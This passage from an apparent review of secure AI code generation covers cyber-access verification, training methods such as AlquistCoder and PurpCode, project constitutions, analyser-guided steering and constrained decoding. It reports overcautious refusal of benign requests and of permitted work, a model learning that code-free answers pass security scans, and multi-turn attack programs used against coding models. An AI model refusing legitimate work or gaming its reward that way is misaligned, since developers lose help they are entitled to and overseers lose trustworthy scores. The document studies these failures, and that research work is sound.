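Another approach is to consider who is asking. In November 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable is broadly available but blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and writing exploits. Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead. Organisations that need fewer restrictions can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

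Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals, depending on their work. It says the safeguards on the company's general models "block most cyber work", and that the company is still trying to reduce false positives for secure coding. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI has a similar arrangement, with unrestricted access only for vetted researchers and for government and corporate partners.

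Verification changes the mix of people behind a dual-use request. In the example above, suppose 700 of the 950 defenders obtain verified access, and one of the 50 attackers gets through the vetting. If the system then blocks the request for everyone else, it wrongly refuses 250 defenders instead of 950 and still stops 49 attackers.

The remaining 250 might include students, independent researchers and developers who only occasionally do security work. Verification also creates new risks, since an attacker could steal a verified account or work inside an approved organisation. Help Net Security reports that enterprise customers outside Anthropic's verification programme can use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for vulnerabilities. This limits what they can do with the model instead of requiring them to qualify for general access.

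### The missing error rate for cyber safeguards

Anthropic's public figures do not show how often its cyber safeguards block legitimate requests. At the June launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken flags, and covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model as well as cybersecurity. The error rate among security professionals could also be high even though the average is low. If security work made up 3% of sessions, the safeguards could interrupt all of them and the overall rate could still be below 5%.

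Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that an updated classifier blocked one known jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases. This figure measures recall for that technique only and does not cover how the classifier handles legitimate requests.

The November figures are more encouraging but still incomplete. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared were probably mistakes. Many of the remaining blocks could still be mistakes too. For example, if the older version made 100 blocks, 80 of them mistaken, and the new version removed 60 of the mistaken ones, half of the remaining 40 would still be wrong. To calculate the false positive rate, we would also need to know how many legitimate requests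 the system allowed.

A useful test would run the safeguards on a large set of coding requests known to be legitimate and report the share they block, with a separate figure for security work. The benign coding prompts in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* are part of such a test.

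## Training the model on written security rules

Most of the rival teams' prompts got past AlquistCoder's intent classifier, so the security of the answers depended heavily on the coding model. Training can make a model less likely to write flawed code, which leaves fewer flaws for later checks to find. Two university teams in the Nova challenge based this training on written documents, but used them very differently.

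### Principles and ingredient lists

In AI safety, a constitution usually means a set of principles for a model to follow. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to such principles, and developers then train it on the revised answers.

AlquistCoder's constitutions are more like lists of ingredients for training examples. Kobza and colleagues keep separate lists of weakness types, programming topics, algorithms and other elements. The list behind the intent classifier has more than 700 entries. "Spyware" appears close to "Sorting algorithms", and neither is marked as acceptable or unacceptable. A program picks entries and inserts them into a prompt, and another language model writes a training example about them.

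The team puts its rules in the instructions for the models that write the example answers. One set of instructions bans vulnerable code even if the user requests it, and calls for input validation and careful handling of edge cases. The coding model is trained only on the requests and answers, without these instructions, so it has to learn the rules from the examples.

### From a weakness to a training example

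The team calls its method Design, Amplify, Refine. In the Design phase, it chooses the lists, sample inputs and prompt templates for one kind of task, such as solving algorithmic problems or refusing malicious requests. In the Amplify phase, a language model turns combinations of these into many varied requests. In the Refine phase, another model corrects or discards bad requests, software removes near-duplicates, and people read 200 random samples from each dataset. A similar process then produces and checks the answers.

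The human readers caught a problem that the software had missed. In the first batch of coding conversations, the user chatted for four turns without mentioning code and then asked for code in the fifth. A model trained on these might have learned to expect code only at the end, so the team changed the template and generated the conversations again.

For vulnerable code, the process starts with a flawed program and derives the request from it. For example, the software might pick SQL injection from the list of weaknesses and customer records from the list of topics.

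1. Mistral Large 2, a language model with relatively weak safeguards, writes a program of 100 to 300 lines that contains the weakness, with no comments to reveal it.
2. Claude 3.5 reads the program and writes a user's question that would lead to it, perhaps asking for a page that searches customers by email domain.
3. Claude 3.5 answers the question with a repaired program, which uses a parameterised query.
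4. CodeGuru scans the repair. If it finds a flaw, Claude tries again with the scan report, and the team discards the example if the flaw remains.

The question and the repaired program become one example for supervised fine-tuning. Working backwards makes the question likely to lead to code with the weakness, which many ordinary programming questions would not do.

The team used similar questions for preference training, but also collected answers from its own fine-tuned model. If that model wrote vulnerable code and Claude wrote safe code, the team marked Claude's answer as preferred and the model's as rejected. These pairs target mistakes the model makes. If only Claude's first draft was vulnerable, the team paired the draft with its repaired version, but considered such pairs less valuable.

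The training method, direct preference optimisation, gives each pair the penalty

−log σ(*β*[log(*p*₊/*q*₊) − log(*p*₋/*q*₋)]).

Here *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probabilities that the model gives the preferred and rejected answers, and *q*₊ and *q*₋ are the probabilities it gave them before this stage. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how sharply the penalty responds to changes in these probabilities. The penalty falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer more than it did before this stage.

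Fine-tuning scores every token of a good answer, but an unsafe database query may differ from a safe one by only a few tokens in a 200-line program. When the model is instead trained on pairs, each made up of a flawed draft and its repair, much of what the two programs share roughly cancels out in the training formula, so the difference between them has more influence.

The preference data also covered other failures. If a user supplied vulnerable code and asked for an unrelated change, the preferred answer made the change and also removed the flaw. If a user asked the model to translate vulnerable code from another language, the preferred answer refused on the grounds that the model works only in Python. That rule suited a Python contest, but a general coding assistant that followed it would turn away developers who are moving old software to a new language.

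### Results at each stage

The final AlquistCoder system wrote secure code much more often than the original model, but an intermediate version refused many harmless requests. Kobza and colleagues report the following results, all in percent.

| Measure | Original model | After fine-tuning | After preference training, version 1 | After preference training, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure answers on the team's coding test | 42.8 | 73.6 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
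| Successful attempts by an attack program to obtain vulnerable code | 38.8 | 17 | 10 | 9.2 |
| Benign requests refused after malicious ones | 0 | 26 | 36.5 | 1.7 |
| Algorithmic problems solved | 51.2 | 57.2 | 56.9 | 55.3 |
| Success on general coding help | 92.4 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 94.8 |

On the secure-coding test, fine-tuning on about 700,000 examples cut the share of insecure answers from 57.2% to 26.4%. The first version of preference training cut it to 10%, although the final preference dataset had only about 22,000 examples.

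Every column except the first includes the guardrails, so the increase from 42.8% to 73.6% reflects the classifiers and rewrites as well as the training. CyberSecEval 2, a public set of security tests from Meta, gives a rough idea of the guardrails' share. On its Python instruction tasks, the final model passed 92.6% without guardrails and 94.0% with them, so most of the final system's security on these tasks came from the model. The guardrails may have contributed more after fine-tuning, when the model still wrote more flawed drafts for them to catch. Without guardrails, the final model refused only 3.9% of legitimate cybersecurity requests, compared with 12% for the complete system.

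The refusals in the third row come from conversations where most messages are malicious but the last is benign. For example, a user might ask for a keylogger, receive a refusal, and then ask how to sort a list. The original model refused none of these final requests, but after the first version of preference training it refused more than a third. A legitimate user who was wrongly refused once might have trouble getting help with anything else in the same conversation.

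The second version nearly eliminated the problem and kept the security gains. Kobza and colleagues do not say exactly which data they changed between the versions. The improvement most likely came from preference pairs that targeted recurring faults, including the refusal of benign questions after malicious ones. In these pairs, the rejected answer showed the fault and the preferred answer helped the user. The fine-tuning data already contained conversations that mixed acceptable and unacceptable requests, but these were evidently not enough to prevent the problem.

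The secure-coding results are harder to interpret because the team used CodeGuru to filter the training answers, to help choose the preferred answers, and to score both the coding test and the attack program. The team also used the same general method to write the training and test questions. The 91.2% therefore shows how well the model avoids flaws that CodeGuru can detect, on questions similar to those in its training.

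CyberSecEval 2 offers a more independent check because it uses its own scanner. The final model scored 92.6% on it, compared with 62.7% for GPT-4, so it had learned more than how to satisfy CodeGuru. But Kobza and colleagues do not report the original contest model's score, so we can't tell how much the training improved results on this test.

### The smaller 2026 model

In their 2026 journal article, Kobza and colleagues apply the same approach to Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. They also introduce two tests. VulnBench contains difficult Python requests that invite insecure code, and MalBench contains conversations in which a user tries to get help with malicious tasks over several turns.

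Czech Technical University's *Model Card for AlquistCoder (DPO)* (2025) gives figures for the released model, though those in the later article may differ. On VulnBench, the model produced vulnerable code 15.1% of the time, compared with 49.7% for Phi-4-mini. It was also no worse at basic programming, solving 77.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard test of short Python functions, compared with 74.4% for Phi-4-mini.

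Training did a lot to keep this small model from writing vulnerable code, but the model was much weaker against malicious requests and still needed the intent classifier to stop them. On MalBench, adding the classifier reduced the model's score for malicious assistance from 65.5% to 13.4%. On requests based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, the score fell from 39.4% to 12.2%.

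Direct comparisons between the two AlquistCoder models' scores are unreliable because the tasks or the scoring probably differed. On CyberSecEval's code-completion tasks, Phi-4-mini had a vulnerability rate of 10.4% before any of this training, slightly lower than the trained 8-billion-parameter model's 10.8%.

Other researchers can examine the approach using CIIRC-NLP's *AlquistCoder-1* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which includes about 140,000 fine-tuning examples and 6,690 preference examples.

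### Teaching the model to recall the rules

The Illinois team, which won the contest, showed its model the rules directly. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage method of rule learning and reinforcement learning.

The rules forbid code that could enable an attack, actionable explanations of attacks, and code with a known weakness, even as a teaching example. They allow secure code, harmless scripts and general explanations of security. A checklist also tells the model to work out what the user wants, look for signs of deception, inspect any code the user supplied, and review each part of its planned answer.

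The CWE catalogue has 943 entries, so the rules for specific weaknesses are too numerous to include in full, and the team gives the model only the guidance relevant to each training request. The team knows which guidance is relevant because, like the AlquistCoder team, it writes the requests from code with known flaws. If a request involves running a shell command, for example, the guidance might explain command injection and show an unsafe and a safe version.

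With this guidance in its prompt, the model reasons about each request and writes eight answers. If any pass automated checks, the team keeps one and uses it, along with the reasoning, for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning prompt omits the detailed guidance and includes only the short list of what is allowed and forbidden, so the model must produce the same reasoning without seeing the guidance. For example, if a user asks for code to load a YAML file, the model should recall the danger of unchecked input and choose `yaml.safe_load` over the riskier `yaml.load`.

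Written rules make a policy easier to inspect, and some of PurpCode's rules are very strict. In one example, a user asks for an email-sending program and tells the model not to consider security measures, and the model refuses. AlquistCoder's policy for such requests is to write a secure version, which would be more useful to a developer who only wanted a short example.

The checklist also requires the model to refuse immediately if it finds vulnerabilities in the user's code. This rule, taken literally, would prevent the model from helping anyone fix insecure software. The trained model does not always follow it. When a user supplied flawed networking code and asked for better performance, the model identified five concerns and planned improvements to address them.

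### Rewarding security and usefulness together

In the second stage, the model trains on about 143,000 prompts and receives a score for each answer. The prompts include tasks likely to produce vulnerable code, malicious requests, ordinary programming problems and basic security questions. CodeGuru checks for vulnerabilities, test cases check whether the code for ordinary problems works, and language models check for unnecessary refusals and for help with malicious requests.

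At first, the model learned that an answer with no code always passes the security scan. The Carnegie Mellon team had a similar problem when its repair model deleted whole programs. Liu and colleagues changed the reward on secure-coding tasks to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code, and 0 for vulnerable code.

The effect of the 0.8 depends on the other answers to the same prompt. The training algorithm, GRPO, gives each answer an advantage of

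(*r* − mean) / standard deviation,

where *r* is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation come from all the answers in the group. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model gives four answers to a difficult request, one a refusal and three vulnerable. The refusal has an advantage of 1.7 and each vulnerable answer −0.6, so the model learns to refuse. If it later gives one secure answer and three refusals, the secure answer has an advantage of 1.7 and each refusal −0.6. The rewards now differ by only 0.2 instead of 0.8, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages just as large. Training therefore favors refusals until the model finds a secure solution, and then pushes it away from them. If the model never finds one, it keeps learning to refuse a request that may be legitimate.

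### PurpCode's gains and its weak point

Liu and colleagues tested the method most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters. All figures in the table are percentages, and higher is better.

| Measure | Before | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code on CodeLMSec | 29.2 | 71.4 | 94.8 |
| Secure code on CyberSecEval | 64.8 | 68.5 | 80.8 |
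| Secure code under replayed contest attacks | 45.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Code both working and secure on CWEval | 40 | 40 | 48 |
| Legitimate cybersecurity requests answered | 84.4 | 62.5 | 92.7 |
| Harmless coding requests with alarming words answered securely | 86.6 | 84.6 | 93.5 |
| Problems solved on HumanEval+ | 83.5 | 81.1 | 83.5 |

Rule learning made the model more secure but also more likely to refuse. The share of legitimate cybersecurity requests that it failed to answer rose from 15.6% to 37.5%, then fell to 7.3% after reinforcement learning. AlquistCoder's refusals also rose before a later round of training reduced them. Rule learning does not always have this effect, however. When the Illinois team trained a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of unanswered requests fell from 9.9% to 6.1% after rule learning and to 2.1% after reinforcement learning.

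The final 32-billion-parameter PurpCode model was about average at answering these requests for a model of mid-2025. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 96.1% and OpenAI's o4-mini 92.5%. Under the replayed contest attacks, PurpCode produced secure code 77.6% of the time, compared with 57.3% for Sonnet 4 and 53.6% for o4-mini. All the models had the same general safety rules in their prompts, so having the rules available does not fully explain PurpCode's advantage.

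PurpCode's results are less impressive on CWEval, which counts an answer only if the code works and is secure. It gained just 8 points. Scores move in steps of 4 points, which suggests that the test has about 25 tasks and that PurpCode probably gained two. In the contest version of their paper, also titled *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) compare PurpCode's 48% with other models' scores, which ranged from 52% for Qwen3-235B to 84% for DeepSeek-R1. They attribute the result to PurpCode's weaker general coding ability. On CodeLMSec, though, DeepSeek-R1 wrote secure code much less often, at 57.8%, so a ranking based only on security scans can differ considerably from one that also requires working code.

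CodeGuru was again part of both the training and the evaluation. It scored the answers to CyberSecEval, to the replayed attacks and to the coding requests that contained alarming words. CodeLMSec uses a different analyser, CodeQL, so PurpCode's large gain on that benchmark is good evidence that it learned more than how to avoid CodeGuru's warnings.

Both analysers could still miss the same flaws, and CodeGuru's gaps may be large. Liu and colleagues collected 8,005 samples of Python code from before recorded security fixes, and CodeGuru confirmed vulnerabilities in only 1,934 (24%). Some of the others may not have contained the flaw, since a fix can involve several files. But any real flaws that CodeGuru missed never became training examples. Wu and colleagues avoid relying on an analyser by grading code with hidden tests of function and security in seven programming languages. Tests like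 these would give a better idea of how far either team's training carries over.

On attacks from the third tournament, the 8-billion-parameter contest model defended 32.8% of conversations before rule learning, 66.7% after it and 81.3% after reinforcement learning. Simple text rules around the model added only 1 percentage point. On attacks from the first tournament, the model already defended 92.1% of conversations after rule learning. The team had used earlier attacks to improve its training, so the third-tournament results are probably a better guide to how the model would handle new attacks.

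The team also found that when an output rule wrongly rejected secure code, the model sometimes became easier to attack later in the same conversation. The team therefore limited its output rules to 13 patterns it was highly confident about.

### Are the written rules responsible?

Liu and colleagues compared PurpCode with two earlier training methods on the 14-billion-parameter model, and both earlier methods had serious side effects. SafeCoder raised the share of secure code on CodeLMSec from 39.6% to 97.9%, but it reduced the share of legitimate cybersecurity requests the model answered from 90.1% to 26.3%. The model's score for code that was both working and secure also fell from 48% to 20%. ProSec kept the model helpful, but the share of safe responses to requests for help with attacks fell from 99.1% to 82.5%. Zeng and colleagues had seen a similar conflict between secure coding and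 refusal.

PurpCode largely avoided both problems. It reached 98.4% on CodeLMSec, answered 97.9% of the legitimate requests and responded safely to 96.2% of the requests for help with attacks. These results support training for security, refusal and usefulness together, but they do not show how much the written rules contributed. PurpCode also differs from the earlier methods in its data, reasoning step and rewards, and no experiment removed only the rules.

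The team tried reinforcement learning without the rule-learning stage but found it ineffective because the model could not yet produce useful reasoning about safety. The model therefore needed some preparation, though examples of good reasoning might have been enough without the rules. AlquistCoder's results also show that a model can learn to write much more secure code without seeing the rules behind its examples.

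Both methods teach rules that apply to software in general. A rule about which of a company's employees may see a customer's records still has to come from the project or the developer's request.

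## Rules and analyser warnings supplied during generation

A developer can give a model rules for one project without retraining it, by putting them in text the model reads as it works. These written rules can cover almost anything, but the model may overlook or misapply them. The alternative is to build a rule into the decoder, the software that picks each token from the probabilities the model calculates. The model cannot write a token that the decoder excludes, but the decoder can enforce only rules that a program can check before the code is complete.

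### A constitution for one project

*Constitutional Spec-Driven Development* (Marri, 2026) puts the rules in a constitution, a versioned file of security requirements for one application. Each requirement has a number, the CWE entry it addresses, a level (MUST, SHOULD or MAY), the constraint, a way to satisfy it and the reason for it. The constitution for Marri's example, a banking application, has 15 requirements. To prevent SQL injection, SEC-002 requires database queries to use parameterised statements or a library that produces them. SEC-010 requires the code to verify the user's permissions every time it accesses a resource.

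The rules shape three documents written before the code: a description of each feature, a plan for building it and a list of small tasks. The coding assistant, Claude in this case, then works through the tasks, and a validation step compares the code with the constitution. A table links every rule to the files and lines that implement it, so a developer who edits a file can see which rules the change affects.

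Marri describes the result as secure "by construction", but the case study also relied on checking the code after Claude wrote it. When the developer asked for a way to filter transactions by amount, Claude pasted the amount into the text of an SQL query, which SEC-002 forbids. It also wrote a function that let any logged-in customer retrieve any account by supplying its number. The constitution did not prevent these flaws, but it gave the validation step clear grounds to reject the code. The validation step caught both flaws, and Claude corrected them when told which rules it had broken.

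One developer used Claude to build the application twice, once with the constitution and once without it. The version built with the constitution had 3 weaknesses, and the other had 11. With the constitution, the first secure build took four days instead of nine.

This is weak evidence for a reduction of that size elsewhere. The developer had security training and knew about the study. Building the same application twice also makes the second attempt easier, and Marri does not say which version came first. The numbers are also small. If each of the 14 weaknesses had been equally likely to appear in either version, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The compliance table adds little, since it lists all 15 rules as fully implemented in the version with three counted weaknesses. Marri acknowledges that the table measures documentation more than security.

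The case study also suggests that a shorter list of rules works better. Compliance was 78% when the prompt contained all 15 rules and 96% when it contained only the three to five relevant to the task. The model probably misses some rules when it is given many. Marri warns that a long constitution may not fit in the text a model can read at once, but 15 short rules would not come close to that limit. Selecting rules also risks leaving out one that the task needs.

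### Principles learned from an agent's own failures

Whoever writes a constitution has to guess in advance where the model will go wrong. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) instead revises the rules in response to an agent's observed mistakes.

They first tested whether coding agents learn from those mistakes unaided. They ran Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all with the same open model, on Python tasks that came with functional and security tests. When shown the security tests their code had failed, the agents fixed 85.7% of the vulnerabilities. In new sessions, the same agents wrote the same type of vulnerability in 26.7% of attempts, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure.

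General security advice made little difference either. The table shows how often agents given different kinds of guidance wrote working code that contained the vulnerability. OWASP is a non-profit organisation that publishes security advice for developers.

| Guidance in the prompt | Attempts with the vulnerability |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| All 218 OWASP secure coding principles | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant OWASP principles | 23.3% |
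| The relevant principle, rewritten for that kind of code | 16.7% |
| Instructions written for the exact task | 6.9% |

Only the last two reductions were statistically significant. Instructions for the exact task are impractical because whoever writes them must already know what the vulnerability will be. PRECEPT therefore tries to produce principles for a kind of code, such as code that redirects a user to another page.

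The approach starts with a library of published principles, which the agent can read in every session. The agent can add notes to each principle on when it applies, what the code must check and which behaviour must remain allowed. Each round of revision has four steps.

1. **Test.** The agent attempts all the training tasks with the current library.
2. **Analyse.** Separate instances of the same model look for the cause of each failure. The library may lack a suitable principle, the agent may not have opened it, the check may be inadequate, or the agent may have applied it so strictly that the code rejects valid input.
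3. **Draft.** The model revises the library to address the cause, without using names or details from the training tasks.
4. **Decide.** The agent attempts the tasks again with the old and new libraries, and a fixed statistical test determines whether the revision may stay.

One published principle was to validate redirect targets, but the agent's code still sent users to any address in the request. After a revision, the code checked the address but missed a shortened form that also leads to another website. PRECEPT then changed the required check.

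The statistical test is lenient. A revision can pass if its measured gain exceeds half the standard error, which a revision with no effect would do by chance about 31% of the time. PRECEPT also rejects any library that clearly lowers the share of working code by more than 3 percentage points. It always measures the drop against the agent's performance without a library, so small losses from successive revisions cannot add up unnoticed.

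Guo and colleagues tested the final libraries on 129 tasks from problem families that PRECEPT had not used for training. Each cell gives the result without a library, then with one.

| Agent | Working code | Working and secure code | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 51.3%, 51.4% | 41.7%, 50.6% | 81.3%, 98.5% |
| Claude Code | 46.3%, 49.8% | 36.9%, 48.5% | 79.7%, 97.1% |
| Qwen Code | 45.0%, 48.9% | 36.9%, 47.8% | 81.9%, 97.8% |

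Security improved without making the code less likely to work, although about half of all attempts still failed the functional tests. In new sessions after a fix, agents using the libraries repeated the same type of vulnerability in 11.5% of attempts, compared with 15.0% for agents using notes they had written for themselves.

The benefit disappeared in real software projects. On 48 tasks from such projects, Codex wrote working and secure code in 6.9% of attempts, with or without a library developed on similar tasks. Guo and colleagues examined 30 tasks where the library had left working but insecure code. About half required knowledge of how the particular project enforces security, and on 10 of the 30, Codex never opened a principle. The agent decides which principles to read and whether they apply, and it can edit code without consulting them. These tasks were also longer, with a median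 of 108 tool calls compared with 9 for the simpler tasks.

Developing each PRECEPT library took between 35,600 and 46,400 agent runs, or 11 to 18 billion input tokens. The finished library also roughly doubles the amount of text the agent reads per task. A library developed with one agent worked about as well for the other two, so the three agents could share one library.

### Analyser warnings in mid-generation

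A constitution or a PRECEPT library supplies rules before the model has made a mistake. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes a control program that intervenes afterwards. It runs the static analyser Semgrep after each new line, provided the unfinished code is valid Python, and stops the model when Semgrep raises a warning.

A model writing a calculator might pass the user's input to Python's `eval`, which can run it as code. Lunghi and colleagues tested two ways to respond.

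With the Comment strategy, the model writes a comment before each block of code about what it will do next. When Semgrep flags `eval`, the control program deletes the code back to the last such comment. It then inserts another comment stating that the model will avoid the issue and including Semgrep's message. The model continues from there.

With the Steering strategy, the control program deletes the flagged line and everything after it. It then adds the warning and a recommended fix to the end of the user's message, with an instruction to ignore the fix if it conflicts with the task. If the same warning returns, the program discards the whole draft, because an earlier choice, such as an imported package, may be leading the model back to the same mistake. The program allows up to five rollbacks. If the warning persists, the model finishes the code with the analyser switched off, so the system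 fails open.

In both strategies, the rollback is automatic, but the model generates the replacement and can repeat the same flaw despite the warning.

Lunghi and colleagues compared these strategies with three methods that repeatedly revise a complete program. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own code without an analyser. FDSP gives the model an analyser's report and tries several repairs. PromSec uses an analyser's findings to guide changes to the code and the prompt. The table shows results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag their solutions. It gives tokens and time as multiples of the amounts needed without guidance.

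| Method | Working code | Working and secure code | Output tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 52.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Comment | 81.3% | 45.7% | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| Steering | 82.2% | 64.4% | 1.7 | 9.6 |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 63.5% | 18.3 | 18.0 |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 66.2% | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| PromSec | 77.6% | 44.7% | 24.1 | 23.3 |

Across three models and three sets of tasks, Comment and Steering used 0.9 to 1.9 times as many output tokens as the unguided model, while the repair loops used up to 24.1 times as many. Comment and Steering did not always save time. DeepSeek writes a program in a few seconds, so running the analyser after every line and restarting the model took longer than writing the program.

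Steering nearly matched the best repair loop, but so did Self-Refine, which suggests that much of the gain does not require an analyser. Steering's main advantage is that it used less than a tenth of Self-Refine's tokens. The gain also depended on the model, and neither of the study's two Qwen2.5 models (14 billion and 72 billion parameters) improved significantly with any method.

The next table shows which Semgrep rules helped under Steering. Each figure, in percentage points, is the share of cases where the program became secure and still worked, minus the share where a working program broke.

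| What the rule flags | DeepSeek | Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of `eval` | +63.6 | −31.6 | −33.3 |
| Loading saved objects with `pickle` | +41.7 | −50.0 | −21.4 |
| Python's standard XML parser | +28.3 | −6.1 | +3.0 |
| Running a string as a shell command | −2.2 | −27.8 | −4.2 |
| A server that listens on every network interface | −23.1 | −25.9 | −15.9 |

The `pickle` figures come from only 6 to 14 cases per model. Satisfying the XML rule only requires replacing the parser with a safer one. Removing `eval` from a calculator is harder because the model must write new code to interpret the input. The Qwen models often deleted the flagged call and then failed to make the program work without it.

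Lunghi and colleagues recommend passing on only warnings with a clear, local fix. That makes sense for weaker models, but it would exclude the `eval` rule, which helped DeepSeek most. It would be better to choose rules separately for each model after testing them. The evidence covers few rules so far, since only 11 of the 225 in the Semgrep set ever interrupted Steering.

### When a rule forbids what the task requires

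The last rule in the table shows how an over-broad warning can damage correct code. One of the test sets, BaxBench, runs each web application in a container, an isolated environment with its own network connection. The tests contact the application from outside, so the specification requires the server to listen on 0.0.0.0, which makes it accept connections through every network interface. Semgrep flags that address because it can expose a server that should be private.

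The warning was wrong for this task. Steering had told the models to put the task first, but they still removed the required address in 79 of the 83 cases where the rule had interrupted a program that worked without guidance. A model that follows the warning typically substitutes an address that only programs in the same container can reach, so the server starts normally but users cannot connect to it.

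Security scores can hide this kind of damage. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and were secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. The share that the benchmark's attacks could exploit also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the attacks could not reach many of the servers. Telling the models to ignore the conflict did not work, so the developer should remove such warnings before the model sees them.

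A principle learned from experience can also be too broad. One PRECEPT principle had Codex fill in templates with a Python function that gives double braces a special meaning. The principle also matched HTML templates that used double braces around a name, so a greeting came out as "Hello, {Alice}!" PRECEPT's test for working code can miss this kind of failure because it pools all the training tasks.

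### Rules the decoder enforces

Constrained decoding enforces some rules by limiting what the model can write. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) specifies phrases that the code must contain or avoid. In C, for example, the constraints can require `snprintf`, which limits how much text a program writes to memory, and ban `sprintf`, which has no such limit.

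The decoder develops several drafts in parallel. At each step, it excludes tokens that might lead to a banned phrase and extends some drafts with the next part of a required phrase. It then keeps drafts at different stages of completing the required phrases, so that it doesn't always force them in at the first opportunity.

On CodeGuard+, Fu and colleagues' set of 91 tasks, this raised the share of code that both worked and was secure from 33.8% to 51.3% for CodeGen, a small model from before 2024. For the larger CodeLlama-34B, that share rose from 49.0% to 60.9%, but the share of code that worked, whether or not it was secure, fell from 81.7% to 69.8%. The decoder sometimes failed to include the required phrases, so the researchers allowed up to 100 attempts to obtain 10 programs that satisfied the rules.

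A program that satisfies the rules may still be insecure, because the decoder checks which phrases the code contains, not what they do. For example, checking that a memory address is valid does not help if the program has already used the address.

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025), a later and larger evaluation, applied the method to more than 1,000 Python tasks and checked the code with three analysers and functional tests. The share of code that both worked and was secure rose for CodeLlama and Mistral but fell for DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder. The results were mixed even though Dai and colleagues had given the method an advantage by choosing the constraints after seeing which weaknesses each model produced without them. They also examined 31 cases where DeepSeek-Coder's code had become secure but stopped working. In about two-thirds of these,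 the model had left out the vulnerable part.

Other recent methods influence the decoder without imposing a strict rule, so they make secure code more likely but cannot guarantee it. In *CoGATE* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a small model trained for security influences the choice of each token, with less influence when its predictions are uncertain. Compared with an earlier method of the same kind, this raised the chance of getting at least one working and secure program in ten attempts by up to 12.6%. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) adjusts the model's internal activations in a direction associated with secure code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of such techniques, reports that this adjustment raised one model's score on CodeGuard+ from 52.8% to 60.3%.

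A strict rule works best when a program can decide at every token whether the model is still complying. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies such a rule to the names of software packages. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register one of those names and wait for a developer to install it. PackMonitor detects when the model is writing an installation command. It then blocks any token that could not lead to a name on an approved list, and lets the name end only when it matches an entry exactly.

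This reduced the share of invented packages to zero for all five models tested and added only 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per response. In an earlier study, putting valid package names in the prompt was much less effective, reducing one model's rate only from 16.1% to 12.2%. The guarantee depends on the list, however. A list of everything in a public registry will also include malicious packages that attackers have already registered.

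Most security rules are harder to enforce because they have to be applied to an unfinished program. If the code has read a user's input but not yet validated it, the validation may come in the next line. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a possible way around this for models that fill in a program over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Between passes, a checker looks for inherently unsafe code structures and for paths by which outside data reaches a dangerous operation without being made safe.

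Enforcement also requires control of the decoder, which companies selling access to a model do not usually give customers. Comment and Steering only require interrupting the model and changing its input. A bank using a commercial model could therefore adopt them, but neither these methods nor a phrase-based decoder would reliably enforce SEC-010. For example, a decoder could require `customer_id` to appear, but it could not ensure that the program compares the customer with the account's owner before returning the account.

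## Static analysis of the finished code

An analyser checking a finished program doesn't have to allow for code that hasn't been written yet. It can search the whole text for known mistakes without running it, so it needs no test data or working server. It is also fast. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) reports scanning 1,355 Python files with two analysers in 77 seconds.

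### Finding a joined query

Suppose a model writes this function to list the customers whose email addresses end in a given domain:

```python
def customers_by_domain(cursor, domain):
    cursor.execute(
        "SELECT name FROM customers WHERE email LIKE '%@" + domain + "'")
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

The function joins the visitor's text to the query, which allows SQL injection. A pattern rule could find this flaw by reporting any call to `execute` whose first argument joins a piece of text to a variable.

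The simplest pattern rules are regular expressions, which search a file's characters. Such a rule can miss code that contains an unexpected line break, and it may also match an example in a comment. Bandit, an analyser for Python, first turns the program into a tree that shows which expression belongs to which call. Semgrep's rules also follow the structure of the code, so spacing doesn't affect what they match.

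The model could spread the same work over several steps:

```python
domain = request.args["domain"]
condition = "email LIKE '%@" + domain + "'"
query = build_query("customers", condition)
cursor.execute(query)
```

The call to `execute` now contains only a variable, so the rule no longer matches. A broader rule could report every call that takes a variable, but it would also report a lot of harmless code.

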